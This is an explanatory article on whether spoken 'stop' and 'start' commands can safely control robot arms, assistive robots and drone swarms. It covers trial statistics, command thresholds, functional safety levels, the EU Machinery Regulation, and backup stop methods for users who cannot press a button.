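The arm also stopped in all 20 trials of "stop", with a median delay of 210 milliseconds after the end of the word, though 20 successes still allow a miss rate of up to 13.9%. The result is hard to interpret because the paper reports no false-stop rate. A detector that halted the arm whenever it heard speech would also have scored 20 out of 20, but its false stops would soon have led the user to switch it off.

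The test participants were laboratory members, and the arm worked over a fixed tray. No wheelchair users took part, though a study with them is under ethics review. That study should include people whose disability affects their speech.

The results are too limited to show that VoiceGuard is safe, but the separate stop path is a good design. It works when the network is down or the language model is slow, and a tester can measure it separately. The paper does not explain how the user releases a stop. The release needs as much care as the stop itself, because an accidental release sets the arm moving.

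### One rule for "start" and "stop"

The *Soma Cube* robot arm, built in 2025, applies the rule described earlier (confidence above 0.9 and at most two changed characters) to "start", "stop" and "retry" alike.

A confidence limit of 0.9 is reasonable for "start", if perhaps a little low, but it is too high for "stop". Suppose the software is 60% confident that it heard a command and this figure is accurate. With the weights used earlier, ignoring a possible "stop" has an expected penalty of 60 (0.6 × 100), while stopping has an expected penalty of 0.4 (0.4 × 1). The arm still ignores the word because 60% is below the limit. For a possible "start", the expected penalty is 0.6 for ignoring the word and 8 (0.4 × 20) for moving, so ignoring it is the better choice.

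The limit on spelling has the opposite fault. If the program compares Korean characters, each of which stands for a syllable, two changes can turn a short command into a different word. The start command "sijakhae" has three characters, and "saenggakhae" ("think") differs from it in two, so the arm could start when one person tells another to think. The stop command has two characters, so any two-character word would match it. This would cause many false stops, though these are safer than false starts. If the program compares the words in Latin letters, the limit is much stricter.

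A builder could keep the method but set different thresholds for each command. "Start" could require an exact match and a confidence above 0.95, while "stop" could allow spelling errors and a much lower confidence.

A spoken command is also too slow for a dependable stop, because the arm sends sound to the speech recogniser in one-second pieces. The paper reports that all of the arm's emergency stops take effect within 100 milliseconds. For a spoken stop, that can only be the time after the software has recognised the command. Someone who says "stop" at the beginning of a piece waits more than half a second before the software sends the recording. But the arm has a physical stop button that cuts the power, so a person within reach of it doesn't have to rely on the spoken command.

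### A drone swarm that asks before it aborts

Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*, set out a more detailed policy. One person supervises several drones by voice. A speech recogniser transcribes each command, and a small language model running on a local computer picks one of 13 actions, the drone or team it applies to, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Fixed rules then decide what happens:

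- If the drone cannot carry out the action in its present state, such as landing when it is already on the ground, the system rejects the command.
- If the confidence is below a lower threshold, the system asks the operator to repeat the command.
- If several drones could be meant, it asks which one.
- If the action is critical, such as "abort", it always asks for confirmation, however high the confidence.
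- It carries out any other command if the confidence reaches a higher threshold, and otherwise asks for confirmation.

The language model also corrects likely transcription errors, for example by changing "drone tree" to "drone three". Each correction lowers the command's confidence score by at least 0.1, which makes the system more likely to ask a question. This precaution is sensible because a correction can turn a harmless mistake into a valid but wrong command. But the language model produces the score itself, and the paper doesn't check how often commands with a given score are right, so the size of the penalty is a guess.

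The researchers tested the system on synthetic speech in 11 accents. Correction raised the share of commands for which the system identified both the action and the drone correctly from 50.6% to 70.5% in clean sound, and from 42.5% to 62.9% in noise. The rate of "catastrophic failures", in which the system wrongly carries out a critical command, fell from 32.0% to 7.4% in clean sound and from 41.4% to 15.3% in noise. Even 7.4% is far too high for a real drone. No human operators took part, so the study didn't measure how many errors people would catch when the system asked for confirmation, or how often they would say "yes" out of habit.

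Confirming "stop" is a mistake, but confirming "abort" can make sense because a false "abort" ends the mission and sets off a new movement, as the drone flies back or lands. "Suspend" makes it hover where it is. Ameri and colleagues found that the language model had trouble telling "abort" from "suspend" and could choose the wrong one for phrases such as "halt" or "stop what you are doing".

A better rule for such phrases would be for the drone to hover immediately and then ask whether to abort. Both mistakes would then do less harm, because the drone would stop at once but would not land without permission. Hovering is not always safe, for example in the path of another aircraft, so the drone would still need to avoid obstacles while it waited for an answer.

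### Can a voice stop serve as the emergency stop?

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, requires the stop function to be available at all times, to override everything else the machine is doing and to respond to a single human action. A voice stop easily meets the single-action requirement, but loud noise, a muted microphone or a sore throat can make it unavailable without warning. Further requirements depend on the type of robot. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots, and ISO 13482 covers personal care robots.

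Functional safety standards, which cover control systems that protect people, also limit how often a protective function may fail. IEC 61508, the general standard, defines safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that is rarely needed, each level limits the probability that it fails when needed, called the probability of failure per demand. The last column of the table gives the size of the smallest voice test that could show such a rate with 95% confidence.

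| Level | Failures per demand | Trials needed, if none fails |
|---|---:|---:|
| SIL 1 | Fewer than 1 in 10 | 29 |
| SIL 2 | Fewer than 1 in 100 | 299 |
| SIL 3 | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |

VoiceGuard's 20 stops are too few to establish even SIL 1, the lowest level. The wheelchair in *Advancing Assistive Robotics* obeyed "stop" in all 100 trials, which gives an upper bound of 3.0% on its failure rate if the trials were independent. That is within the range for SIL 1 but not SIL 2.

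This comparison favors voice, because IEC 61508 uses these figures only for functions needed no more than about once a year. For functions needed more often, it limits failures per hour, as does ISO 13849-1, which many machine builders use for control systems. The SIL 1 limit is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. If a user needs the voice stop once a day to prevent an injury and the robot misses it 1% of the time, it fails once in 2,400 hours, about 40 times the limit. To meet the limit, the robot could miss no more than one "stop" in about 4,200, and showing this would take around 12,500 trials without a miss.

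Passing such a test would not be enough to meet the standards, which also cover how engineers design and check the system, partly because some faults are not random. A worn switch may fail at any time, but a recogniser that misses a particular person's "stop" is likely to miss it again when they repeat it. Adding a second microphone to the same software would not help much, since the software would fail on the same voices.

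The Eurofighter Typhoon offers a precedent for keeping safety-critical functions off voice control. Its pilots can operate many cockpit functions by speech, but they must use manual controls to lower the landing gear or release weapons. This is so even though each pilot records their voice in advance and speaks into a microphone in the oxygen mask, which both help the recogniser. However, a pilot has working hands and switches within reach, which many users of assistive robots do not.

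### What European law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026). It replaces a 2006 directive that requires most machines to have at least one emergency stop device. The European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices (MD Annex I 1.2.4.3)* deals mainly with the mushroom-shaped push button.

The new rules on controls also seem to assume that people can see and touch a control, so they do not fit a microphone well. The European Union's regulation requires a control device to be clearly visible and usable without hesitation or loss of time. The device must also withstand foreseeable forces, with particular attention to emergency stops, which frightened people hit hard.

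The rules for starting a machine are also a problem for voice control. A machine may start, or restart after a stop, only when someone voluntarily operates a control provided for that purpose. Where there is a hazard, the control must work only through a deliberate action. A robot that starts because someone said "let's go" to a friend would be hard to reconcile with these rules, as would the arm described earlier that resumes work when it hears "okay". Machines built specially for research and used temporarily in laboratories are exempt, so a laboratory prototype may have controls that a product could not.

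An independent body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. This wording may not cover a recogniser that stops learning before it is sold. Gowling WLG reads it more broadly than it is written, as covering any machinery that uses machine learning for a safety function.

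The obligation also depends on whether the builder relies on the voice stop for safety. The regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. If the arm is safe only because the user can say "stop", the voice stop is a safety function. If speed limits, force limits and a button already make the arm safe enough, the builder has a much better case for treating the voice stop as a convenience.

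A company that designs a voice-controlled robot now should expect the requirements to change while the product is on sale. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Machinery Regulation and takes machinery out of the full high-risk rules of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains that the European Commission must now write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation. The Commission has until August 2028, and Social Europe's opinion article *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises the gap this leaves.

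### When the user cannot press a button

A stop button is a strong safeguard because it doesn't rely on speech recognition, so noise, accent and illness don't affect it. Anyone nearby can use it, and a tester can check it in seconds. The person pressing it can feel it move, whereas someone who says "stop" has to wait to see whether the robot halts.

But a stop button is useless to someone who cannot reach or press it, and some people need a robot arm because they cannot do these things. Xiao and Cossovich note that an assistive arm moves towards the user's body and that the user often cannot physically intervene. For these users, a voice stop that works 95% of the time is far better than none.

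Depending on their disability, a person may be able to stop the robot by pressing a switch with their head or chin, or by blowing into a tube. A caregiver can also carry a wireless stop button, but it helps only while the caregiver is watching. Using two different methods together is much safer than using either alone. If a voice stop and a head switch each fail 5% of the time, and for unrelated reasons, both will fail together only 0.25% of the time.

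The builder can also make the arm move only while the user keeps making a steady sound, such as a hum. The arm then stops if the microphone fails or noise drowns out the voice. Humming would be tiring during long tasks and impossible for some users, and the software would have to tell the hum from the noise of a vacuum cleaner. This safeguard would be most useful for the last few centimetres before the arm reaches the user's face.

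Some users can stop the robot only by voice. For them, the builder should set the speed and force limits as if the voice stop did not exist, so that the arm cannot seriously injure the user even if the speech recognizer misses every "stop".
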